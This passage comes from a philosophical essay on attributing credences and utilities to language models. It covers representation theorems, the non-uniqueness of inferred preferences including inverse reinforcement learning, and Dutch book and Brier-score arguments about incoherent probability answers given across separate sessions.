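Doubling every utility and adding 3 gives 140/200, which is still 0.7. So the credence doesn't depend on the zero and unit of the utility scale, which are arbitrary.

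The method needs a lot from Maria, including an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth doesn't affect how much she values the prizes. Elliott gives the example of someone who gets a puppy or a kitten depending on whether puppies spread disease. A puppy is a worse prize if they do, so a preference between such gambles mixes the person's credence in the proposition with their feelings about it. Ramsey avoided this in his last step by writing the proposition into the prizes ("the concert, and the train is late"), but he couldn't do so in the coin step, where the prizes have to be swapped. Elliott's own theorems don't need ethically neutral propositions.

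Ramsey also imagined persuading the subject that the experimenter could bring about any possible world. Richard Jeffrey objected that believing this would greatly change anyone's credences. According to Elliott, Richard Bradley's remedy is to ask people to choose *as if* the options were real. Researchers who give a language model choices in a prompt usually do the same. But even in a fresh session, the wording of the offer may shift the credence it is supposed to measure.

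### What the theorems prove

A representation theorem lists conditions on preferences and proves that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising some objective. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known one in the 1940s. Their agent chooses between lotteries with stated probabilities, and it has to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: it can compare any two lotteries, where indifference counts as a comparison.
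- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes outcomes that are infinitely good or bad.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, if she gets water otherwise in both cases.

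An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and its utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. As Keeling and Street note, the theorem takes the probabilities as given, so we can't use it to work out the agent's credences. Anyone who applies it to a chatbot's choices between a "60% chance" of one thing and a "30% chance" of another is assuming that the chatbot takes those percentages at face value.

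Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 does without stated probabilities. His agent chooses between acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. The agent has to rank all acts completely and transitively. If two acts lead to the same outcome in the rain, that shared outcome must not affect which act it prefers; Savage called this the sure-thing principle. The agent must rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state, and if it would rather win £10 on rain than on dry weather, it must also rather win £1,000 on rain. It can't be indifferent to everything. Finally, it must be possible to divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one small part never reverses a strict preference. (Savage added a technical condition for acts with infinitely many outcomes.)

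Savage derived both a utility function and a single credence for every event from these preferences alone. The utility function is again unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This looks like what we need to attribute numbers through the intentional stance. Bruno de Finetti's theorem on betting, by comparison, starts from probabilities that the agent has already announced.

### Two forecasts behind the same choices

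Savage's unique credence depends on an assumption that the agent's choices do not test. In the umbrella example, one interpreter could keep the original utilities and give the agent equal credence in rain and dry weather. Another could give it a credence of 0.25 in rain, double every utility in the rain, and multiply every utility in dry weather by two thirds.

| | First interpreter | Second interpreter |
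|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credence in dry weather | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Umbrella in the rain | 6 | 12 |
| Umbrella in the dry | 6 | 4 |
| No umbrella in the rain | 0 | 0 |
| No umbrella in the dry | 10 | 6.67 |

Both interpreters calculate an expected utility of 6 for carrying the umbrella and 5 for leaving it. The agreement extends to every act. If $p_s$ is the credence in state $s$ and $u_s(o)$ the utility of outcome $o$ in that state, then

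$$\sum_s p_s\,u_s(o_s) = \sum_s (p_s k_s)\,\frac{u_s(o_s)}{k_s}$$

for any positive numbers $k_s$, and the new credences $p_s k_s$ are proper probabilities as long as they add up to 1. Here $k$ is 0.5 for rain and 1.5 for dry weather.

Savage's axioms don't exclude the second interpretation. They require the agent to rank outcomes in the same *order* in every state, and doubling every outcome's utility in rain doesn't change that order. He got a unique credence by considering only representations in which an outcome has the same *utility* in every state. This assumption is often reasonable but sometimes false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a standard way to find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely. She is offered a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. If one claim is that it will rain, and she needs the dollar for the bus on wet days,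 she might choose the dollar for rain even though she thinks rain unlikely.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help either. Suppose it sees a barometer reading that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. The first interpreter expects its credence in rain to rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second expects a rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The umbrella is now worth 6 and going without it 2.5 on the first interpreter's numbers, compared with 8 and 3.33 on the second's. The second pair is the first multiplied by four thirds, so the two interpreters still predict the same choices.

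David Lewis argued in 1983 that the problem is general. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, illustrates it with three possible worlds that don't differ in anything Karl, Lewis's subject, will ever observe or do. For example, they might differ only in what happens in a remote galaxy after his death. On one interpretation, Karl gives them credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values them at 3, 6 and 9. On another, the credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and the values are 7, 7 and 5. In both cases the three worlds have a total credence of 0.6 and a credence-weighted average value of 7, so Karl's choices and responses to evidence are the same, even though on the second interpretation he is certain that the third world isn't the actual one.

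Elliott argues that this is consistent with Savage's theorem because the theorem starts from a complete ranking of acts, which actual choices don't provide. An actual choice reveals at most which available option the agent liked best, and nobody can choose to make an arbitrary proposition true. Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis's argument uses, doesn't give unique credences even from a complete ranking.

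### Fitting the numbers and having them

The interpreters of the umbrella agent at least agree that its credences are probabilities. Zynda (2000) argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences don't establish even that. Suppose we measure an agent's degrees of belief on a scale from 1 to 10, with $b = 9p + 1$. Rain and dry weather at $p = 0.5$ now get 5.5 each, which breaks the laws of probability because they add up to 11 while certainty gets only 10. But an agent that weights each utility by $b - 1$ instead of by $p$ makes exactly the same choices, since every total is nine times larger. The preferences are a reason to choose $p$ over $b$ only if we have already decided that the agent maximises expected utility.

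*Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when two representations express the same thing, and develops a "structural" realism on which believing in credences does not mean believing in particular numbers. This seems the right answer to Zynda's example, where the two scales would express the same facts in different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. It doesn't help with the umbrella agent, because the two interpreters disagree about whether rain is as likely as not, and no change of units can remove that disagreement.

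Easwaran (2014) says in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that nothing in representation theorems indicates that the probability function built from a person's preferences must match her degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that these theorems can neither show what credences and utilities are nor justify the rule that we should have probabilistic credences and maximise expected utility. Part of the difficulty is that real people often break the axioms, so if credences were by definition whatever Savage's theorem delivers, those people would have none. A theorist may introduce a technical word for the numbers that fit an ideal chooser, but we would learn little from it about anyone's confidence.

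Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raise another objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), using the example of a Zen monk who has no preferences. He is equally content with whatever happens, so his choices reveal nothing about his beliefs, yet he may be quite sure that the sun is shining and doubt that it will last. If this monk is possible, having a credence can't consist in having certain preferences. Ramsey himself seems to have given up the psychological reading of his theory in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency for anyone who acts to maximise expected utility.

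Interpretationists have a reply to most of this. They claim that an agent's credences are the ones given by the best interpretation, not just any numbers that fit the choices. Lewis thought that a good interpretation must also be charitable, meaning that it should attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. If it has rained on about half of the days when the barometer stood where it stands now, charity favours the interpreter who says 0.5. Simplicity favours the same interpreter, who needs only one utility for carrying an umbrella, while the other needs two. Lewis's theory can also deal with the monk. As Elliott explains it, a state counts as a particular belief because of what it *typically* does in creatures of that kind. The monk can be confident that the sun is shining because he is in a state that guides the choices of ordinary people, who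 do have preferences.

This reply rules out some interpretations, but Elliott notes that Lewis gave little argument that it would rule out enough of them. Simplicity also gives the wrong answer for the woman who needs the bus fare, unless the interpreter knows about the bus. Both principles are harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear which attitudes would be reasonable for something whose "life" consists of predicting text and then pleasing raters, or which systems count as typical members of its kind. Someone who takes credences to be real inner states would look inside the network, because numbers that fit a system's choices perfectly may correspond to nothing inside it, as with the delivery robot and its fixed instruction.

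### What a finite record supports

Even with state-independent utilities and a cooperative agent, an interpreter sees only finitely many choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that Savage's theorem concerns preferences in every conceivable comparison, and that axioms such as continuity have no content for a finite list of options. The example of the coding agent shows how much precision the interpreter loses as a result.

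Suppose an agent values a working repair at 100, a faulty one at 0, and handing the problem back to the user at 60. If the agent submits the repair, its credence that the repair works must be at least 0.6. In a second session with the same evidence, the user says she would be glad to look at the code, which raises the value of handing the problem back to 80. This time the agent hands it back, so its credence is at most 0.8. Together, the two choices place its credence between 0.6 and 0.8. Reporting the midpoint, 0.7, would be more precise than these choices justify.

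That calculation assumed the utilities were known. If the interpreter doesn't know the value $v$ of handing the problem back, the first choice shows only that $100p \geq v$. A credence of 0.9 with a $v$ of 80 fits, and so does a credence of 0.3 with a $v$ of 20. Listing the possible credences and utilities separately would lose information, because a credence of 0.3 and a $v$ of 80 each appear in some acceptable pair but don't fit the choice together. So when neither is known, the interpreter should attribute a set of credence–utility pairs. A range of utilities is enough if something else fixes the credences, such as the agent's acceptance of stated chances, and a set of credences is enough if something else fixes the utilities. Andrews likewise suggests that, once a model passes tests of consistency, researchers could study the whole set of credences and utilities compatible with its choices.

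A range of this kind describes the interpreter's ignorance, and observing one more choice, with $v$ at 70, would halve the range. Philosophers also use sets of probabilities for agents whose own confidence is imprecise, and they disagree about what the sets mean. Elliott describes two common readings. On the first, each probability function in the set is a way of making the agent's vague opinion precise. On the second, the set records only the comparisons that hold under every function in it, such as that rain is more likely than snow. He prefers a third, on which the set means whatever its role in a successful theory requires.

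Imprecise credences can show up in behaviour. If one jar holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds an unknown mixture of the two, many people would rather bet on the known jar, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single credence can explain both preferences, because red and black in the unknown jar would each need a probability below 0.5. A set of credences in red running from 0.3 to 0.7 can explain them if the person judges each bet by its worst case, since either bet on the unknown jar then has a 0.3 chance of winning, compared with 0.5 for the known jar. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found it in language models in 2026. For a model that behaves like this, a set of credences together with the worst-case rule is a better attribution than any one number. Where the only evidence is a short record, an interpreter should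 report the range and leave open whether the agent's credences are more precise.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The coding agent's utilities were stipulated, but researchers usually want to find out the utilities of a system that has learned from data. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and an algorithm searches for a way of acting that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. If a robot always drives around a patch of mud, even when the detour is long, the algorithm assigns a larger penalty to the mud than to the detour.

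Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early algorithms for this in 2000 and recognised then that the answer isn't unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Researchers therefore add their own criteria, such as favouring rewards that make the observed behaviour *clearly* better than the alternatives.

Real agents also make mistakes, and a common way to allow for them is to suppose that better options are only more probable:

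$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)} + e^{\beta u(B)}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks what it prefers. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the option it prefers. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time. The formula then gives $\beta\,(u(A) - u(B)) \approx 1$. This holds if A is better by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, or if A is better by 1/2 and $\beta$ is 2. It also holds if B is better by 1 and $\beta$ is $-1$, which would describe an agent that prefers B but systematically tends to choose A.

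Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is surprisingly hard to justify dismissing the last possibility, though nobody takes it seriously. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An interpreter sees only the behaviour and has to recover both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann first proved that the behaviour alone isn't enough, since almost any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour.

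The obvious remedy, choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward, can't be relied on to find the sensible interpretation and may well favour strange ones. Consider a chess player who sometimes loses her queen. We would say that she wants to win and overlooks certain threats. But her moves also fit a perfect planner whose reward is to make exactly those moves, a perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards and has none. Given a description of her moves, each of these strange pairs takes only a few extra words to specify, so none is much more complicated than the simplest pair possible. The sensible interpretation has to describe her aims and her blind spots separately, which contains more information than her moves do and probably takes longer to state.

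Watching her in more games wouldn't help, because the strange pairs fit those games too. This is a problem for the interpretationist's appeal to simplicity and limits what Dennett's argument from real patterns can establish. A short description of behaviour may prove that it has a pattern without showing which part of the pattern is desire and which part is error.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an interpreter needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. Some of these assumptions seem safe. If the chess player stops losing her queen when she gets ten more minutes, it is natural to say that the extra time brought her play closer to what she wanted. With a chess program, an engineer can also find the code that scores positions and the limit on how many moves ahead it searches. Raising the limit changes the moves but not the scores.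 Calling the scores the program's goal and the limit a source of error is still an interpretation, but each corresponds to a separate part of the program. Researchers rarely find such a clear division inside a language model.

### Does everything maximise something?

A similar objection applies to every attribution of utility. Whatever a system does, someone can assign a utility of 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to doing anything else. A rock then maximises expected utility by lying still, and a chatbot can do so by producing gibberish. If everything maximises expected utility in this sense, we seem to learn nothing about a system from the fact that it does.

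An interpreter can remove apparent violations of the axioms by redescribing the outcomes. Suppose a model picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. These choices violate transitivity, so no ranking of the three fruits fits them. But the interpreter can remove the cycle by replacing "apple" with two outcomes, "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and "an apple when the alternative was a cherry". The theorems are still true if outcomes can be redescribed this way, but they no longer exclude any behaviour.

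The objection that some utility function fits any behavior is correct only if the interpreter may describe outcomes however she likes. If she must specify the outcomes in advance, an agent can behave in ways that no utility function over them fits. For a coding agent, the outcomes might be whether the program works, how long the job took, and whether the user's files are intact.

The proportion of choice patterns that consistency rules out rises steeply with the number of options. With three options there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice. Only two of these are cycles, so a system that chose at random would look consistent 75% of the time, and a perfect ranking is almost no evidence of a utility function. With five options, 120 of the 1,024 patterns are consistent, or about 12%. With ten options the proportion is about one in ten million, so a perfect ranking would be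 very hard to get by chance.

Besides chance, the interpreter has to rule out superficial explanations. A system that always chose the option with the longest name would also rank ten outcomes with perfect consistency, but its utilities would stop predicting its choices once someone renamed the options. So the interpreter also has to keep the utilities fixed when the wording, the order of the options or the session changes, and use them to predict choices that weren't used to estimate them. Similarly, credences should change when the agent gets relevant evidence but not when only the stakes change. Otherwise the interpreter can explain any awkward choice by adjusting them.

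These restrictions defeat the triviality objection, but they don't make the numbers unique. The two interpreters of the umbrella agent can both fix their outcomes in advance, keep their utilities constant and predict every new choice correctly. To decide between 0.5 and 0.25, they would need evidence of the agent's confidence other than its choices.

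## What does a Dutch book show when a model answers prompts and places no bets?

An interpreter who cannot tell from an agent's choices whether it gives rain a probability of 0.5 or 0.25 can try asking it. A language model will answer with a number. One such answer is hard to fault before the outcome is known, but two can conflict. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain in Boston tomorrow and, in another session, 0.6 to no rain there tomorrow. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so at least one must be wrong whatever the weather turns out to be. Philosophers traditionally explain this kind of error in terms of bets, which is awkward here because the model hasn't placed any.

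### De Finetti's theorem

We can treat a model's probabilities as the prices at which it will buy or sell tickets. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.6, it will pay a bettor 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If it also gives no rain a probability of 0.6, it will pay another 60p for a ticket on no rain. The two tickets cost £1.20 and exactly one of them will pay £1, so the model loses 20p whether or not it rains. If both probabilities were 0.4, the bettor could buy both tickets from the model for 80p and collect £1. In both cases the bettor has made a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss.

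In 1937, Bruno de Finetti published a theorem about any finite list of stated probabilities. The list is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability. A Dutch book, which is a set of bets priced at the stated probabilities that loses money in every outcome, exists if and only if the list is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman with independent proofs, in 1955, that coherent prices are safe from Dutch books. Their result matters because avoiding a sure loss would be little reason to become coherent if coherent agents faced one too.

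Coherent prices are safe from a Dutch book. If the prices come from a probability distribution, every bet at those prices breaks even on average under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that lost money in every outcome would lose money on average, so no such combination exists.

A graph with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other shows why a bettor can always exploit incoherent prices. Tomorrow will be either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between those two. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the shortest way back lowers both numbers equally, so the bettor sells the model equal amounts of both tickets. With more events, the line becomes a many-sided solid in more dimensions. A flat surface can still separate the solid from any point outside it, and the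 tilt of that surface gives the sizes of the bets.

### How much a bettor could guarantee

Answers of 0.51 and 0.51 are incoherent too, but less so than 0.6 and 0.6. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per pound of stake, where the stake is the amount a ticket pays out. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. The bettor then looks for

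$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest value this worst-case profit can reach under any allowed choice of stakes. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor with any sure profit could increase it without limit by raising the stakes. Computers can solve this problem quickly as a linear program, which maximises a number $t$ on condition that the profit in every outcome is at least $t$.

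For answers of 0.6 and 0.6, the best stakes are $-\tfrac12$ on each event. If it rains, the bettor makes

$$-\tfrac12(1-0.6) - \tfrac12(0-0.6) = -0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1,$$

and the sum comes to 0.1 again if it stays dry. The guaranteed profit is therefore 10p per pound staked. The earlier figure of 20p was for two £1 tickets, or £2 of stake.

The same number is also a distance. Andrews and Sarkar show that

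$$\ell(p) = \min_{q\ \text{coherent}}\ \max_i\ |q_i - p_i|,$$

the largest single gap between the model's answers and the nearest coherent forecast. Here the nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 and 0.5, and each answer is off by 0.10. Half of the proof is short. At the coherent prices $q$ any set of bets breaks even on average, and the model's prices are never further from $q$ than the gap, so a pound of stakes can't guarantee more than the gap. A standard result about linear programs, duality, shows that the bettor can always get that much.

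Exploiting less obvious conflicts takes more bets. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. The best plan is to stake a third of a pound on each part and a third against the whole, which earns about 1.1p whatever the return. The nearest coherent forecast raises both parts by 0.011 and lowers the whole by the same amount.

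A model can score zero even if its forecasts are implausible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, which is perfectly coherent. The score also depends on what the researcher asks, since adding events can raise it but never lower it. A model may score zero on rain and no rain, but score higher once someone also asks about rain *and* wind. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

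### What the betting argument assumes

The Dutch book theorem holds for any list of numbers, whatever produced them. The traditional argument that an agent with incoherent credences is irrational also relies on assumptions about the agent, and several of these don't fit a prompted model well.

Dutch book arguments assume that a credence is a fair price, at which the agent would take either side of a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can refuse to bet. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, adds that the usual reason to expect people to bet at their credences is that they maximise expected utility. That reason may not apply to someone whose credences break the laws of probability.

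Experimenters can encourage people to state their real credences by paying them with a scoring rule. For example, someone who announces $x$ might get $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. With a credence of 0.6, announcing 0.6 has an expected payment of 76 cents and announcing 0.9 only 67, so people expect to earn the most by reporting their real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model can't receive the payment, and that it might not care about money even if it had a bank account. A prompt that promises payment just gives the model more text to continue, and a model that writes "I accept the bet" has produced another answer without buying anything.

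The argument also assumes that each extra pound is worth the same to the bettor. Otherwise a person who is 60% sure of rain might pay 60p for a £1 ticket but refuse to pay £600,000 for a £1 million one. Rabinowicz thinks the assumption is reasonable for moderate sums, but we have no reason to think that any sum is worth anything to a model. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by using profit only as a unit for measuring incoherence, because nobody can trade against the answers they collected. That is legitimate, but the profit then no longer represents any harm to the model.

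A Dutch book argument assumes that bets that are fair one at a time are also fair together, but one bet can affect whether another is worth taking. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives the example of a woman who has bet a lot that she will buy no more bets today, and who may therefore have good reason to refuse a fair bet on something else. Rabinowicz argues more generally that a competent agent who looks at the whole package will see that it guarantees a loss and turn it down. So the bookie can exploit only an agent that decides on each bet separately.

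Separate sessions meet this condition, because the session that buys the ticket on no rain has no information about another session's purchase of the ticket on rain. But this also weakens the charge of irrationality. Rabinowicz says that the exploiter must not know more than the agent, since even a fully rational agent can lose to someone better informed. Here the bettor has read both answers, while each session has access only to its own. A bettor could also profit from two people who disagree about the rain, by buying a ticket from one and selling it to the other, and this would not make either of them irrational.

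Finally, the agent has to stand by its prices. Suppose that on Monday a woman gives a probability of 0.6 to rain on Friday, and on Wednesday she gives 0.4. She would lose money to a bettor who traded with her on both days, but she may just have seen a new forecast. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, takes seriously the objection that beliefs held at different times need not be consistent in the way that simultaneous ones should be. This excuse doesn't apply to a model when both sessions start from the same weights, contain the same evidence, and differ only in the question.

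Other parts of the prompt can change too, so Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing coherence only within that role. Andrews and Sarkar follow this advice by giving every session the same instruction. This keeps answers the model gives as a convinced flat-earther separate from those it gives as the ordinary assistant. Sharing a role doesn't establish that two sessions are one agent, though someone who attributes credences to the weights under a given prompt can reasonably treat them as one.

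### What the sure loss might reveal

A model that only answers questions has nothing to lose, so the crudest reading of a Dutch book, that an incoherent agent is disposed to lose money, is plainly false of it. That reading is weak even for people. Christensen remarks that no clever bookie knows his degrees of belief and can compel him to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Hájek's observation that a bookie could reverse all the bets and hand the incoherent agent a sure *gain*. The reading could become true of a larger system. If a company let software trade at prices that a model had stated in separate sessions, other traders could exploit any inconsistencies among them. The company would bear the loss, and could prevent it by having the software compare prices before trading.

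Brian Skyrms, developing an idea of Ramsey's, treated the loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains and a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't are together just £1 under another description, so someone who values the pair at £1.20 is giving one thing two different values. On this account the agent has to value bets but doesn't have to place any. Rabinowicz doubts that such valuations must involve logical confusion, because the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts. A knife may be more useful than a fork, but someone who already has a knife gains more from a fork than from a second knife. Likewise, someone can find each ticket acceptable and still reject the pair.

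Christensen thinks Skyrms locates the fault in the wrong place. If someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, the mistake is in their beliefs, and it would be a mistake even in a creature that had beliefs but no preferences. The objection matters here because some language models, if they have beliefs, may have no preferences.

Christensen instead holds that a credence *sanctions* certain bets as fair. A credence of 2/3 sanctions risking £200 to win £100, other things being equal, whether or not the believer wants to bet, likes risk or has £200. If a set of credences sanctions bets that together guarantee a loss, and we can work this out without knowing anything about the weather, Christensen concludes that something is wrong with the credences themselves. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability and says it isn't a conclusive proof.

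*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* challenges the link between credences and bets, including Christensen's version. Its example is Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. The essay considers six ways of connecting his credences to bets and rejects them all.

If the credences only make certain bets likely, the fault may lie in how Joachim responds to them. If a man responds to falling in love by eating only mud and leaves for a week, we would fault his diet rather than call it irrational to fall in love. If the credences *require* the bets, the argument defeats itself, because a person with irrational credences should correct them before betting. If they only give him *some reason* to bet, a sure loss proves little. Believing that a car is two years old gives someone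 some reason to buy it for £5,000, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles gives them some reason to sell it for £500. It is fine to hold both beliefs, provided the buyer considers both before paying.

These objections seem strong against using bets to *prove* that incoherence is irrational, but they don't defend Joachim's credences, which looked wrong before anyone mentioned a bet. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani brings the argument closer to ordinary logic by counting an agent as incoherent if the bets it would accept as fair lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved. The tickets on rain and no rain still lose if "rain" means snow. By this standard, giving different probabilities to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" is not a logical inconsistency, because the loss depends on what "left" and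 "right" mean. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count it as a failure of coherence, since the two sentences describe the same situation.

Christensen's reading suits a prompted model better than Skyrms's because it requires neither money nor preferences. But it does require credences, and they must belong to one believer at one time. A Dutch book against a model's answers can't establish either condition. It shows only that the credences are incoherent if both conditions hold.

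Inconsistent answers can leave users worse off whether or not the model has credences. Suppose a company sells both ice cream and umbrellas, and each division uses the model to price insurance. The ice cream division asks for the probability of rain, gets 0.6, and pays £600 for a policy that pays £1,000 if it rains. The umbrella division asks for the probability of dry weather, also gets 0.6, and pays £600 for a policy that pays £1,000 if it stays dry. The company has spent £1,200 to receive £1,000 whatever the weather. A single user may also be worse off. Someone who hires a tent whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.5 will hire one after asking about rain but not after asking about dry weather, because the second answer implies a 0.4 chance of rain.

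Andrews and Sarkar designed their main test for such cases, with one question per session, because different users' questions reach a model with no shared context. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, similarly argues that an answer should not depend on how the question is worded, because the user chooses the wording freely and it carries no evidence about the answer. This reading of a Dutch book assumes the least and is the most useful for someone who only wants reliable advice. But it doesn't support attributing credences to the model, since two barometers that disagreed would mislead their owner in the same way.

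### Accuracy without bets

Incoherent answers have a further defect that we can describe without mentioning bets. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better. If it rains, answers of 0.6 and 0.6 score

$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.$$

Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If it stays dry, the two terms in each sum swap and the totals stay the same. So the coherent pair is more accurate in either case.

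This is true of incoherent forecasts in general. Dragonevskiy gives a geometric proof, extending earlier work by Joel Predd and colleagues. Take the coherent forecast nearest to the model's answers, measuring distance by squared gaps. Its Brier score is better in every possible outcome, by at least the squared distance between the two forecasts. In the example this distance is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, which is exactly the difference between 0.52 and 0.50. (The linear program measures distance by the largest single gap, so in more complicated cases it can pick a different nearest forecast.)

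No forecast can score better than a coherent one both when it rains and when it stays dry. For example, coherent answers of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain score 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it stays dry, where lower is better. Any forecast that does better than this in dry weather does worse in the rain.

The result shows only that the incoherent pair scores worse than one particular coherent forecast, and it may well score better than others. If it stays dry, 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather is far more accurate than the coherent 0.9 and 0.1. We also can't tell from the nearest coherent forecast which of the original answers was mistaken. If the evidence supported a 0.6 chance of rain, the model should have changed only its answer about dry weather, to 0.4, and the expected score would have been 0.48.

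The accuracy argument replaces the assumptions about betting with an assumption about purpose, that stated probabilities should be close to the truth, as measured by a score like Brier's. This assumption fits a model acting as a forecaster quite well, but not one writing dialogue for a muddled character, whose contradictory forecasts may be what the user wanted.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

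Both arguments set an unrealistic standard for beliefs about logic and mathematics, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Any claim that is true in every possible outcome must have a probability of 1, however hard it is to prove. The number 1,000,003 is prime, so anyone who gives this a probability of 0.7 will sell for 70p a ticket that pays £1 if it is prime, and will certainly lose 30p. Yet 0.7 might be a sensible answer from someone who has tried only a few divisors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a person with no idea whether a claim is a logical truth may reasonably be 50% confident in it, or have no particular confidence.

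Even checking for coherence can become unmanageable. Twenty logically independent claims have more than a million possible combinations of truth and falsity. Dragonevskiy notes that checking the coherence of a set of logically related claims is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast. Researchers avoid this difficulty by asking about a modest number of events whose relations they already know, or by looking only for conflicts among a few claims at a time.

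In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a less strict standard for a reasoner with limited computing power. The reasoner posts prices for logical and mathematical claims each day and revises them as it calculates. It may misprice a theorem for a while, but no trader with a reasonably fast strategy should be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Andrews observes that de Finetti's theorem and logical induction share the principle that coherence consists in leaving nothing to exploit. But logical induction applies only in the long run, so no finite set of prompted answers can violate it.

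### Where incoherent answers come from

The example about rain involves no hard mathematics, so limited computing power is a poor excuse for it. Suppose that the two answers of 0.6 keep turning up. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The model's credences are incoherent. It has a settled confidence of 0.6 in rain and of 0.6 in no rain, and it reports both correctly.
- Its credences are unstable. In the session about rain it has a credence of 0.6 in rain, while in the session about dry weather it has a credence of 0.4 in rain. Each session is coherent.
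- It reports its credences badly. It is 50% confident of rain throughout, but tends to write a higher number for whatever the question mentions.
- It has no credence about the rain. It writes 0.6 because numbers like that often follow such questions in its training text.

Repeating each question is the easiest test. If random variation causes the conflict, averaging many answers should remove most of it. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model gave identical answers on all five attempts in 95% of cases, so randomness explained little of its incoherence. Unstable credences could still be the cause, because a credence might change consistently with the wording of a question, and repeating the same wording wouldn't reveal that.

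A researcher could instead ask about rain later in the session about dry weather. An answer of 0.4 would suggest that the answers within each session are coherent. But the earlier answer is now in the model's context, so the model can simply subtract it from 1. Andrews and Sarkar faced a similar ambiguity. When they put all their questions about one share into a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model may have a coherent view of the share that it uses only when the questions appear together, or it may just be making the percentages add up to 100.

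A theorem by Dragonevskiy shows how a model could become unstable by learning its training text perfectly. For example, a text might have two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Each has a favourite style but sometimes uses the other's. If 60% of passages in the first style come from the first author, a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in that style and, by symmetry, 0.4 in the second. It therefore gives 0.6 both to the claim in the first style and to its denial in the second, although it is coherent within each style.

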